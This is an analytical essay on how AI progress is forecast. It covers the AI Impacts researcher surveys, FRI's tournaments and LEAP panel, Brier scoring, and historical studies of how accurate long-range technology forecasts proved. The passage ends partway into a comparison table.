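Analysing papers seems to avoid the biases of committees that choose their own topics, since the software treats every term alike, while committee members may have reputations or budgets to protect. It also covers researchers whom surveys rarely reach. In the JRC's 2024 edition, Microsoft and Google were among the four organisations with the most documents on its AI signals, whereas most respondents to NISTEP's survey were academics.

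Publication records also cover fields that are out of fashion. NISTEP's 2010 survey had no AI topics, but "neural network" was the most connected concept in Krenn and colleagues' network from 2005 until 2011. The network covers only AI papers, though, so it could not have shown that AI was about to overtake other fields.

But people still make choices at every stage. JRC staff decide which signals are real, and in 2021 they left out the most important group of AI signals. People also checked Science4Cast's list of concepts by hand. The papers reflect what researchers, reviewers and funders thought worth pursuing, so measures of growth include those preferences. An expert on a committee can argue for an idea that hardly anyone is working on, but the JRC's filter excludes a term with only four papers.

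Language models may add a bias towards conventional ideas. Ajith and colleagues used them to generate a year of imaginary research papers, which were less diverse and less novel than those people wrote in the same period.

### Why these methods don't reach 10 to 25 years

The tests by Li and colleagues covered about three months, those by Ajith and colleagues covered a year, and those in Science4Cast covered at most five years. The JRC gives no dates for its signals. Nobody has shown that any of these methods works over ten years, and testing a language model over that period without leakage would mean either waiting ten years or using a model trained only on text from before 2017.

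Vocabulary is a more basic obstacle. A network of concepts from 2013 could not have predicted links to "large language models", because hardly anyone used the term then. If the number of AI papers kept doubling every 23 months, about 97% of the AI papers that exist ten years from now would have been written after today. Growth will probably slow before then, but a method that extrapolates from today's terms would still miss much of the field.

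These methods also measure what researchers write about, not what AI systems can do. "Machine unlearning", making a model forget part of its training data, is one of the JRC's signals for 2024. Its rapid growth shows that many researchers want to make models forget, but not whether they will succeed. Similarly, a network could have shown years ago that researchers were combining language models with mathematical proof, but not whether a model would solve hundreds of research problems in 2026 or in 2046. Predicting test scores comes closer to predicting capabilities, but someone must first describe the experiment, and by then the system usually exists.

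## Surveys that ask for dates and probabilities

Two organisations ask people to estimate the years or probabilities of future advances in AI. AI Impacts, a research group, surveys researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. It uses a single round, so respondents don't see each other's answers as they would in a Delphi survey. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a nonprofit, compares experts' forecasts with those of "superforecasters", people who made unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments.

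### The AI Impacts surveys

Katja Grace of AI Impacts has led the survey four times. In 2016 she and her co-authors wrote to 1,634 people who had published at two machine learning conferences (Grace, Salvatier et al., *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, 2017). For the October 2023 survey, they added four more conferences and journals, offered each respondent $50 and reached about 18,500 working email addresses. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the 2023 results, and a journal version with the same title (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) also covers the 2022 survey. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, and in October 2025 she described the results as "coming soon" in AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

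The table shows the years in which the respondents' combined forecast reached a 10% and a 50% chance.

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| Response rate | 21% | 17% | 15% |
| Machines outperform humans at every task: 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Machines outperform humans at every task: 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Machines can do every occupation: 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
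| Machines can do every occupation: 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The date by which respondents gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do every task barely changed in the six years to 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the 14 months to October 2023. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 during those 14 months. Other forecasts also moved earlier. The median date for AGI on the forecasting website Metaculus went from 2039 in 2023 to 2031 in 2025.

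Before ChatGPT, opinion was much more stable. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports a 50% date of 2060 from a late-2019 survey of machine learning researchers. When some of the 2016 respondents were asked again, their combined date moved from 2062 to 2076, but the group was so small that the change could be chance.

One of the dates in the table has passed. The 2016 respondents gave a 10% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2025, and this did not happen. That outcome is consistent with a good 10% forecast, but it would also have been the more likely outcome if the true chance had been 40%.

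### How three answers become one date

AI Impacts asks about timing in two ways. Half of the respondents estimate how many years it will take for the chance of an advance to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimate the probability that the advance will happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. For the question about when machines will be able to do every task, the longest period is 40 years, because an early survey used 40 by mistake and Grace and her co-authors kept it so that the results would stay comparable.

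Either way, each respondent gives three years, each paired with a probability. The researchers fit a gamma distribution, a curve often used to model waiting times, to these three points. The curve rises from 0% towards 100%, and two adjustable numbers set its shape and scale. Because two numbers are usually too few to match three points exactly, the curve usually passes near the points rather than through all of them. For each future year, the researchers then average the probabilities from all the respondents' curves. The published date is the year in which this average reaches 50%.

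An invented example with three respondents shows what the averaging does. In the simplest gamma curve, the chance that an advance arrives within t years is:

P(t) = 1 − 2^(−t/m)

Here m is the number of years until that respondent's chance reaches 50%. Suppose the three values of m are 10, 20 and 100.

| Respondent | 50% date | Chance within 23 years |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 years | 80% |
| B | 20 years | 55% |
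| C | 100 years | 15% |
| Average | | 50% |

The published date would be 23 years away, although the middle respondent said 20 years and the three answers average 43. So 2047 is not the year a typical respondent gave. AI Impacts (2024) published a separate report by Tom Adamczewski on how best to analyse these forecasts.

Averaging the curves keeps extreme answers from distorting the result much. When respondents wrote "never", the researchers entered 100 million years. These entries would have made an average of the dates meaningless, but each adds a probability close to zero to the averaged curve.

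### How much the form of the question matters

In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, some respondents were asked for the year by which an event would reach a given probability, and their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outperforming humans at every task by 2040. Others were asked for the probability of the event by a given year, and their forecast reached 50% in 2057. Respondents were assigned to the two forms at random, so the 17-year gap must come almost entirely from the form of the question. It is larger than the 13-year shift in the overall forecast, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the 2023 survey.

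Grace and colleagues do not know which form of the question is more accurate, so they gave both equal weight. The date of 2047 is a compromise between two groups that gave very different answers. The groups may have differed because a list of years that ends 40 years ahead makes distant dates seem reasonable.

The researchers also used a less direct method: they asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their area of AI had covered since they began working in it, and extended that rate into the future. The median result was 19 years, close to the answer from the fixed-probability form.

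The gap between tasks and occupations was even larger, with the 50% date for occupations 69 years after the date for tasks. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that can do every task better and more cheaply than a person should be able to do every job. In both cases, AI Impacts told respondents to consider whether machines could do the work, not whether firms would adopt them.

The gap between the dates for tasks and occupations has several possible explanations. Respondents answered the question about occupations after dating the automation of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and these concrete cases may have made them more cautious. Some may have thought about adoption despite the instructions, or associated physical work more with jobs than with tasks. Only the question about tasks told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.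 The same community can't sensibly hold both dates, so anyone who quotes one should quote the other too.

### What the researchers expected AI to do, and when

In 2023 AI Impacts also asked when 39 narrower tasks would become feasible. Each respondent estimated dates for four of them, which gave about 250 estimates per task. A task counted as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could build a system for it in less than a year if it chose to. Respondents therefore didn't have to predict whether a company would choose to build the system, but the feasibility of some tasks is hard to check because possibly nobody has tried to build the systems.

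The respondents gave 33 of the 39 tasks at least a 50% chance within ten years. The table includes the six they expected to take longer.

| Task | 50% date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Build a website that takes payments, from a set of specifications | 2028 or earlier | Probably feasible: models complete about half of software tasks that take a skilled person 12 hours |
| Repeat a study from a leading machine learning conference | 2035 | Unclear: agents can do much of the engineering |
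| Work out the physical laws of a virtual world by exploring it | 2035 | Unclear |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2040 | Not feasible |
| Carry out a machine learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference | 2042 | Not shown: authors rejected both results in the case studies of open-ended research |
| Routinely choose and prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2045 | Partly: AI proves such theorems, but people still choose most of the problems |
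| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 2050 | Arrived in 2026 |

Progress on the physical task and the research task is consistent with the forecasts so far. The respondents were most wrong about mathematics, which they put last on the list. They expected AI to write a bestselling novel in about 2030 and to solve a famous mathematical problem about 20 years later, but AI solved one before 2030.

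The 2016 survey also had mixed results. Its respondents expected AI to write high-school essays by 2026 and drive trucks by 2027. Chatbots could write passable school essays by the end of 2022, about four years earlier than expected. The date for trucks is still a year away.

The forecast dates have not moved steadily earlier from one survey to the next. From 2022 to 2023, they moved earlier for 21 of 32 tasks and later for 11, and the average shift was only one year. Of the 18 tasks that the researchers could compare with 2016, 15 had later dates in the newer surveys, even though AI had advanced a great deal in between. Respondents may have become more aware of how hard it is to make a system reliable. The survey method itself can also produce late dates, because AI Impacts kept tasks on the list that AI might already have mastered, and the fitted curve always puts the 50% point in the future.

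About 81% of respondents thought it likely or very likely that at least some leading AI systems in 2043 would be able to talk like a human expert on most topics. Given current models' results on PhD-level science questions, this has arguably come true 17 years early. Asked about 2028, 61% thought it unlikely that users of typical leading systems would be able to learn the true reasons for a system's choices.

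### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

AI Impacts defined the mathematical task as taking a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, and solving one "without more input from humans". The Clay Mathematics Institute named the seven Millennium problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time of the survey. The respondents gave AI a 50% chance of completing the task by 2050, 27 years after the survey.

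In September 2026 an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns whether the equations for moving fluids can break down, as reported in Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859. It concerns where the zeta function equals zero, and these points determine how the prime numbers are spread among the other numbers.

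Alpöge published the proof as 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day, independent mathematicians used several checking programs to confirm that all the steps were valid, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*.

The proof came 24 years before the respondents' 50% date, but it does not quite fit the task because, strictly judged, the machine had human input. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood, according to the Hindustan Times article *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can understand why*. Claude then supplied key steps and, in Alpöge's words, "far outpaced me".

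OpenAI's October manuscripts come closer to the survey's wording, because the model worked with little help. On the same day, OpenAI announced that one of its models had proved the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said he had never expected to see that result proved in his lifetime, according to Hindustan Times' *AI may have solved the most important problem in mathematics*. The task on the list has therefore almost certainly been feasible since 2026, even without the Riemann proof.

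A 50% date of 2050 does not rule out success in 2026. If the combined forecast followed the simplest gamma curve, the chance of success within three years would have been:

1 − 2^(−3/27) = 7%

Events with a 7% chance happen about once in 14 cases, so this result alone would be weak evidence against the forecasters. It is stronger evidence because other forecasts about AI and mathematics also missed in the same direction.

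People who knew far more about the problem, and were much closer to the date, did no better. On 10 August 2026, Anthropic reported in *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* that Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had raised the share of zeros known to obey it from at least 41.6% to at least 67.2%. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* described the problem as "no closer to being solved than it was a week ago". Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had speculated that a proof with AI might come in 2050. FRI's superforecasters gave a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of 2026.

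The error in 2023 did not come mainly from asking the wrong people. Because a proof either exists or does not, a failed attempt in August gave outsiders little information about how far away a successful one was.

### The 2022 tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters made forecasts about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics, looking from a few years ahead to the end of the century. FRI rewarded accurate forecasts and persuasive arguments. Participants disagreed greatly about the distant future. The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%.

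Nobody can check the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament's long-range forecasts for decades, but 38 of its questions had been settled by mid-2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on those 38.

They were not equally accurate about AI. The table shows the average probability that each group had given to four results that occurred.

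| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score that AI reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score that AI reached on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score that AI reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
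| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Longterm Wiki's *Forecasting Research Institute* also gives the two averages. Both groups underestimated AI on all four questions, the superforecasters by more. They were most surprised by AI's performance at the Olympiad, a yearly contest for the world's best school pupils. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached a silver-medal score in 2024, and models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold in July 2025.

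Superforecasters often start from how often similar things have happened. This works well for elections and wars, where the next few years usually resemble the last few, but it probably made them too cautious about a technology that was advancing faster and faster. The experts had the advantage of knowing what laboratories were working on.

The table exaggerates the experts' lead a little, because it includes only advances that happened. Someone who gave every imaginable advance a high probability would do very well on this list. A fair comparison must also include the advances that did not happen, as the Brier score is meant to do.

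### The Brier score

The Brier score measures how far a probability was from what happened. For a yes-or-no question, it is:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, a completely wrong one scores 1, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

For the Olympiad question, the experts' average forecast of 8.6% gets a score of (0.086 − 1)² = 0.84, and the superforecasters' 2.3% gets (0.023 − 1)² = 0.95. Both are much worse than the 0.25 that a 50% forecast would get. If no AI system had reached gold by 2025, the scores would have been 0.007 and 0.0005, slightly better for the superforecasters.

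Forecasters can't improve their expected score by exaggerating. If an event really has a 10% chance, a forecaster who says 10% can expect to score:

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09

If an event has a 10% chance of happening, someone who forecasts 50% can expect a Brier score of 0.25, and someone who forecasts 5% can expect 0.0925. In general, if the true chance is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which is lowest when p = q. Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best by stating the probability they believe.

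The example also shows why one question can't show who is the better forecaster. The person who says 10% has an expected advantage of only 0.0025 over the person who says 5%, while the result of a single question can change either person's score by 0.8 or more. Seeing the difference takes many questions that don't all depend on the same event.

FRI also uses the Brier score to compare people with language models on ForecastBench, a test with questions about future events. Superforecasters scored 0.081 and OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 0.101, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. FRI reported that GPT-4, released two years before GPT-4.5, had scored 0.131. These scores are a poor guide to long-range skill, however. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* points out that only a fraction of the questions have been settled, mostly those with the shortest horizons. Good Judgment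 sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the comparison, but the point is correct.

One-year forecasts about AI have been fairly accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that the median forecast in a separate survey about progress in 2025 was about right on most tests of AI's abilities. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the respondents underestimated the growth in AI companies' revenue and overestimated how much the public would care about AI.

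These respondents also expected human-level AI by 2030, much earlier than most of the people AI Impacts surveyed. Their success at predicting test scores might mean that people who expect fast progress are better informed, or only that scores are easy to extrapolate by a year. It is weak evidence for their 2030 date, because a forecaster can predict next year's scores well without knowing which obstacles will appear later.

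### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In November 2025 FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a group of 339 experts it planned to survey about once a month for three years. They include computer scientists, people from AI companies, economists and policy researchers. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) presents the project as a way to map what these groups expect and why. Because FRI surveys the same people each time, it can track when individuals change their minds, which AI Impacts can't do because it uses a new sample for each survey.

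FRI described three scenarios for AI in 2030 and asked experts how likely each was. In the rapid one, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, does years of research in days or weeks, outcompetes any human software engineer and develops new cures for cancer. In the slow one, it is a useful assistant but not transformative. *Introducing LEAP* reports that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance and slow progress 28%, which leaves 49% for the moderate scenario. The median expert expected AI's effect by 2040 to be comparable to that of electricity or cars.

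According to *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025), the survey asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario, at the end of 2030, as the best match for the progress that had occurred. The figures for 2030 are therefore predicted shares of the panel, not probabilities of each scenario. A panellist who is sure that progress will be moderate but expects 23% of her colleagues to call it rapid would answer 23% for the rapid scenario. So would a panellist who thinks there is a 23% chance that everyone will call it rapid and a 77% chance that nobody will. Only the second thinks there is any chance that most of the panel will call progress rapid.

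The blogger titotal made the same criticism in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, and FRI changed the wording of its report, according to a comment on its announcement. The question is easy to score, because FRI can count the panel's votes in 2030. Nobody would have to decide whether an AI novel was good enough for a Pulitzer, or whether three of the four achievements in the rapid scenario were enough. But the results describe the panel's expected opinion of progress, not the chance that each scenario will come true.

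The Forecasting Research Institute's question on Millennium problems was clearer. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports a survey on AI in science, answered in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. They gave the probability that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040, according to FRI's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. About a year later, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result resolved the question as yes for all three dates, including 2030 and 2040, which were meant to show how fast people expected AI to improve over 15 years.

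The fourth set of questions from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) covered AI research itself, and panellists' forecasts for a coding test in 2030 differed widely. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* notes that both experts and superforecasters had underestimated progress on earlier tests. FRI's eighth set, published on 2 June 2026, asked again about long-term progress, including dates for AGI and the length of tasks in METR's measurements. For the first time, FRI also repeated a question from the panel's first survey in 2025 (*Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026).

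Summaries of surveys can mislead even when the questions are sound. In February 2026, FRI described superforecasters as "bullish" about AI beating them on ForecastBench. Good Judgment replied in *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* that the full report gave a much more cautious picture.

### Objections and replies

#### Most people don't answer

About 85% of the people AI Impacts contacted in 2023 did not take part. If researchers with strong opinions were more likely to reply, the results would not represent the field. Grace answers that a 15% response rate is normal for a survey of this size, and that a similar survey of AI researchers got only 4%. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Only about 10% of respondents had a particular interest in the social effects of very advanced AI. Those who had hardly thought about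 the subject gave a median 5% chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe, the same as everyone else.

These are good replies to the charge that activists dominated the survey, but they are less convincing on whether it represents the people who build AI. In samples the researchers compared, people in industry were only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. People with at least 1,000 citations were also less likely to reply. The survey therefore underrepresents the people who build AI, as Japan's Delphi surveys and the AAAI poll do, though to a lesser extent.

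#### Wording changes the answers

The 17-year gap between the two question forms is small compared with how much estimates of very low probabilities can shift. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* describes a study by the institute in which college graduates estimated the risk that AI would cause human extinction. Those who first saw the odds of some rare events gave estimates about 750,000 times lower than those who did not.

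Grace and colleagues accept that such effects make the survey less accurate, but reply that AI researchers are used to numbers and may be less easily swayed. They also word their questions in several ways and publish the differences in the answers, which few other exercises do. Because they have kept the questions almost identical since 2016, the effects of wording should be similar each time, so the change from 2060 to 2047 is better evidence than either date alone.

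#### Experts can be wrong together

Averaging many guesses works well when the errors are independent, because some people guess too high and others too low. AI researchers read the same papers and saw the same launch of ChatGPT, so many of their errors probably point the same way. For N people whose individual errors have a typical size s and a correlation r, the typical error of their average is:

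s × √(r + (1 − r) ÷ N)

Suppose s is 20 years and N is 1,714, the number of people who answered the question about every task. If their errors were independent (r = 0), the average would typically be wrong by about half a year. If the correlation were only 0.25, the average would typically be wrong by ten years, and surveying another million people would barely reduce that error.

Averages of noisy guesses can still be fairly accurate, as Grace and her co-authors point out, but averaging reduces only the errors that people don't share. The narrow band around the 2023 forecast shows how precisely the survey measured the average opinion of AI researchers, not how close that opinion is to the truth.

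The scoring has the same problem. One mistake about the pace of AI would produce all four misses on the tournament's AI questions, so they are not four independent tests. Forecasters who were too cautious in 2022 might be too optimistic if progress slowed, and these questions could not have revealed that.

#### Small details can decide a question

Whether the proof of the Riemann hypothesis fulfils a forecast depends on the question's wording. It counts under LEAP's wording, but human help would disqualify it under the AI Impacts wording. A question about when the Clay Institute would award its prize would still be open, because the institute's rules require publication and then at least two years for mathematicians to accept the proof. A question about whether anyone would prove the hypothesis might not have tested AI at all. On the same day as Alpöge's announcement, a Stanford mathematician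 announced a rival 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo had written without AI. Mathematicians are still checking it.

A judge's decision about whether an event happened can change a forecaster's score considerably. A forecast of 10% scores 0.81 if the judge decides the event happened and 0.01 if not. Over 38 questions, that one decision would change the average score by 0.021, slightly more than the gap between superforecasters and GPT-4.5 on ForecastBench.

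Organisers can reduce the problem by writing the rules in advance, naming a judge and asking several versions of the same question. This is hard to do well for events decades away. In 2023, a sensible person writing a question about AI proving a famous theorem would have worried about whether the proof was correct. Few people would have thought to specify how to judge the result if a computer had checked 17 million lines of proof before any mathematician understood why it worked.

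## What vague and precise projections can tell us about future AI capabilities

People usually argue over the wording of a projection only when it is precise enough to turn out wrong. The table compares how precise the projections from ten forecasting exercises are and who later checks them against what happened.

| Exercise | Who is asked | Horizon | Date? | Probability? | Threshold? | Ranking? | Who checks afterwards |
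|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GESDA's Radar | Small workshops of researchers, plus a survey for the scores | 5, 10 and 25 years | Yes | No | Rarely | Yes, of topics | A panel reviewed the method in 2026; no published check of past entries |
| Japan's Delphi surveys | Thousands of experts, mostly Japanese | About 30 years | Yes, a median year | No | Sometimes | Yes, by importance | NISTEP, after about 20 years |
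| 2019 US roadmap | 91 researchers | 5 to 20 years | Yes | No | Sometimes | No | None known |
| AAAI survey, 2025 | 475 members of its community | None | No | Only in words such as "unlikely" | No | No | None known |
| NATO's 2020 and 2023 reports | Defence researchers | 20 years | Yes | No | Yes, readiness level 9 | Yes, by impact | None known, but later editions revise the ratings |
| OECD scenarios | The paper's authors, using expert ratings of AI | To 2030 | Yes | No | Partly | No | None known |
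| Joint Research Centre's weak signals | Nobody: software and staff sort papers | None | No | No | Yes, for recent growth | No | None known |
| Science4Cast | Nobody: programs rank pairs of concepts | Up to 5 years | Yes | Scores only | Yes, a first shared paper | Yes | The organisers, against later papers |
| AI Impacts surveys | Published AI researchers | Open | Yes | Yes | For most tasks | No | Later surveys repeat the questions |
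| Forecasting Research Institute | Experts, superforecasters and the public | From about a year to 2100 | Yes | Yes | Usually | No | The institute, as questions resolve |

A projection needs more than a date to be checkable, as the Radar's entries and many of NISTEP's topics show. Science4Cast set the date, the threshold and the evidence beforehand, so a program could do the scoring.

### Turning a trend into a question

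*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) suggests handling loosely worded predictions about AI by finding the part that observable behaviour could confirm or refute, while trying not to make it stronger or weaker than the predictor meant. Turning that part into a forecasting question also requires a threshold, a deadline, a source of evidence and a person to decide doubtful cases.

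The 25-year entry in GESDA's *World-modelling and embodied AI* projects that AI with a body will match humans at manipulating objects by about 2050. Yet the five-year entry on hardware in *Robotics and Embodied Intelligence*, another brief in the same GESDA Radar, is titled "Robots become master manipulators". The text under that title projects only that robots will take on tasks that need greater dexterity in shops, warehouses, recycling plants and factories. The brief also reports that robots still struggle to fold clothes and that their hands are far from human dexterity. The two entries are compatible only if "master" is a much lower standard than "human-like".

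Here are three questions that someone could write from the 25-year entry:

| Question, with a deadline of 31 December 2050 | Who decides, and from what |
|---|---|
| A. Will any company sell a robot that it describes as having human-like abilities to handle objects? | Anyone, from the company's advertising |
| B. Will one model of robot, with no remote operator, complete at least 90 of 100 household tasks in homes it has never entered, taking at most twice as long as a typical adult? | An independent laboratory, from a list of tasks fixed in advance |
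| C. Will a robot work as a hotel room cleaner for three months with no more breakages and complaints than the median human cleaner? | A named research institute, from the records of at least ten hotels |

Question A was close to a "yes" by November 2025, a month after GESDA's projection, when the World Internet Conference (2025) published a description of a company whose service robots supposedly "possess human-like generalization abilities in operation". Question B requires a real test, but a robot could pass and still be too unreliable to leave alone in a kitchen. Question C is the closest to what most people would mean by human-like, though the answer also depends on whether hotels are willing to try the robot and share their records.

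Even within question B, the required success rate matters a great deal. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the best robot completes 20% of the tasks at the start of 2026, and that its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) double at a steady rate. If they double every two years, the success rate s after t years follows from:

s ÷ (1 − s) = 0.25 × 2^(t/2)

| Success rate required | Year reached if the odds double every two years | Year reached if they double every three years |
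|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2030 | 2032 |
| 90% | 2036 | 2042 |
| 99% | 2043 | 2052 |
| 99.9% | 2050 | 2062 |

At a given rate of improvement, robots become "human-like" in 2030 or 2050, depending on the threshold. Two experts who disagree about the rate but both set the threshold at 90% give dates only six years apart. Much of the apparent disagreement about the future of robots could therefore come from different definitions of "human-like".

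The strict thresholds make a practical difference. If a household puts away 50 dishes a day, a robot that handles 99% of them safely breaks one every two days on average, which few people would call human-like, while a robot that handles 99.9% safely breaks one every 20 days.

Turning an entry into questions also loses some of its content. The three questions leave out the exploration, advanced self-awareness and real-time learning in the original entry, each of which could take several questions to cover. A forecaster who wanted to keep the whole projection could ask whether a named judge would say in 2050 that it had come true. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, describes this approach but warns that it can be prohibitively expensive.

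### How often long-range technology forecasts came true

Several researchers have checked old forecasts. The best-known list of such forecasts comes from *The Year 2000*, a 1967 book by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute, an American think tank. It named 100 innovations that they thought "very likely" in the last third of the twentieth century.

For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from *The Year 2000* on a five-point scale. *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) explains that a forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". About 45% of the forecasts met this standard. The business use of computers and satellite broadcasts received at home got some of the best ratings, while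 human hibernation and mining with nuclear explosives got some of the worst.

Kahn and Wiener listed 100 innovations and wrote that they would probably agree with 90–95% of the estimates that these were very likely to arrive before 2000. If that means they expected at least 90 of the 100 to arrive, they were wildly overconfident. Muehlhauser leans towards this reading because the book separately lists 25 "less likely" innovations, which Kahn and Wiener gave even odds, give or take a factor of five. That is a chance of between 17% and 83%, which implies a chance above 83% for the items on the main list.

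Albright reports that about 80% of the forecasts in computing and communication were right, but fewer than about half in every other field. He attributes the success in computing and communication to steady trends that were already visible in 1967, as computers became more capable and cheaper every year. The economist John Kay draws a similar contrast in *The future is not what it used to be* (1998), writing that someone who had extended past trends in 1966 would have expected too much change in transport, medicines and materials, and too little only in electronics.

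*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) compared forecasts from many sources. Of the nine features it studied, only the forecasting method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect on accuracy. Quantitative methods, such as extending a measured trend, were more accurate than methods based on opinion. But expert forecasts named the most events that eventually happened, so experts seem to be better at judging whether something will happen, while trends seem better for predicting when. Forecasters were as likely to expect an advance too late as too early.

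Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as a success only if the event happened within 30% of the forecast horizon on either side of the predicted year. For example, a forecast made in 2000 for 2010 had to come true between 2007 and 2013. About 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, compared with 14% of longer-range forecasts.

Carie Mullins, one of the four researchers, also extended the work for the US Department of Defense. According to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026), her team took 2,279 forecasts from 300 documents, found 2,092 specific enough to assess, and verified 1,055, leaving about half of the usable forecasts unchecked.

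Kott and Perconti (2018) found much higher rates in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*. They took 81 statements about 2020 from five publications of the 1990s, one of them an adventure novel. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged whether each technology existed anywhere in the world, with partial credit allowed. A technology counted as existing if it was on sale, in experimental use, or had a prototype that had passed its tests. The average score was 0.76. Statements about information, such as sensing and cyber warfare, scored 0.87, and statements about weapons, armour and vehicles scored 0.65.

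Several choices made those scores higher. Kott and Perconti dropped statements that were too vague to judge and removed the forecasters' caveats, so "might, if research goes well" became "will". They did not count technologies that appeared without anyone predicting them, which they call perhaps the most profound limitation of their study. They also kept some contradictory statements, such as that electromagnetic guns would operate on an aircraft and that no such guns would be available on aircraft or ground vehicles. At most one of the two can be right, and if one is, that is little evidence of foresight. However, they published in 2018, so technologies that arrived in the last two years before the deadline could not raise the score.

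Armstrong and Sotala took a database of 257 AI predictions made since 1950 and reduced 95 of them to a single date each for the arrival of human-level AI. The experts' dates often differed by 50 years, and 15 of the predicted dates had already passed without human-level AI being built. About a third of the expert predictions put it 16 to 25 years away, regardless of when they were made. A prediction in that range is soon enough to matter to a funder, but the expert is unlikely to face the result.

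Armstrong and Sotala's most quoted finding, that experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, was a mistake. *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) showed that they had misread a column in their spreadsheet. It recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether an expert had made it, so some people appeared in both groups. Both accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the predictions again, 54% of those by researchers working on AGI lay 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. The experts do seem to differ, at least in optimism, but this doesn't show which group is more accurate.

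### Why the success rates are hard to compare

| Study | Forecasts | Horizon | What counted as a success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 from one book | 33 years | A panel's average rating | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | Many sources | Mostly up to 20 years | The event happened within 30% of the horizon on either side | 38–39% up to 10 years, 14% beyond |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 on military technology | 20–30 years | A working system by 2020, with partial credit | 76% |
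| Armstrong and Sotala | 95 on human-level AI | Varied | Nothing: they compared the dates with each other | No success rate |

The scoring rule alone can change how accurate forecasts appear, so the last column by itself does not show that military forecasters in the 1990s were five times as good as other people. Ten invented forecasts, all made in 2000 for 2020 and assessed in 2027, illustrate this. Two of the advances arrived in 2007 and 2010, two in 2018 and 2019, and one in 2024. Two were half finished in 2020 and were still half finished in 2027. Researchers were still working on two others and had abandoned the last one.

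| Scoring rule | Successes | Rate |
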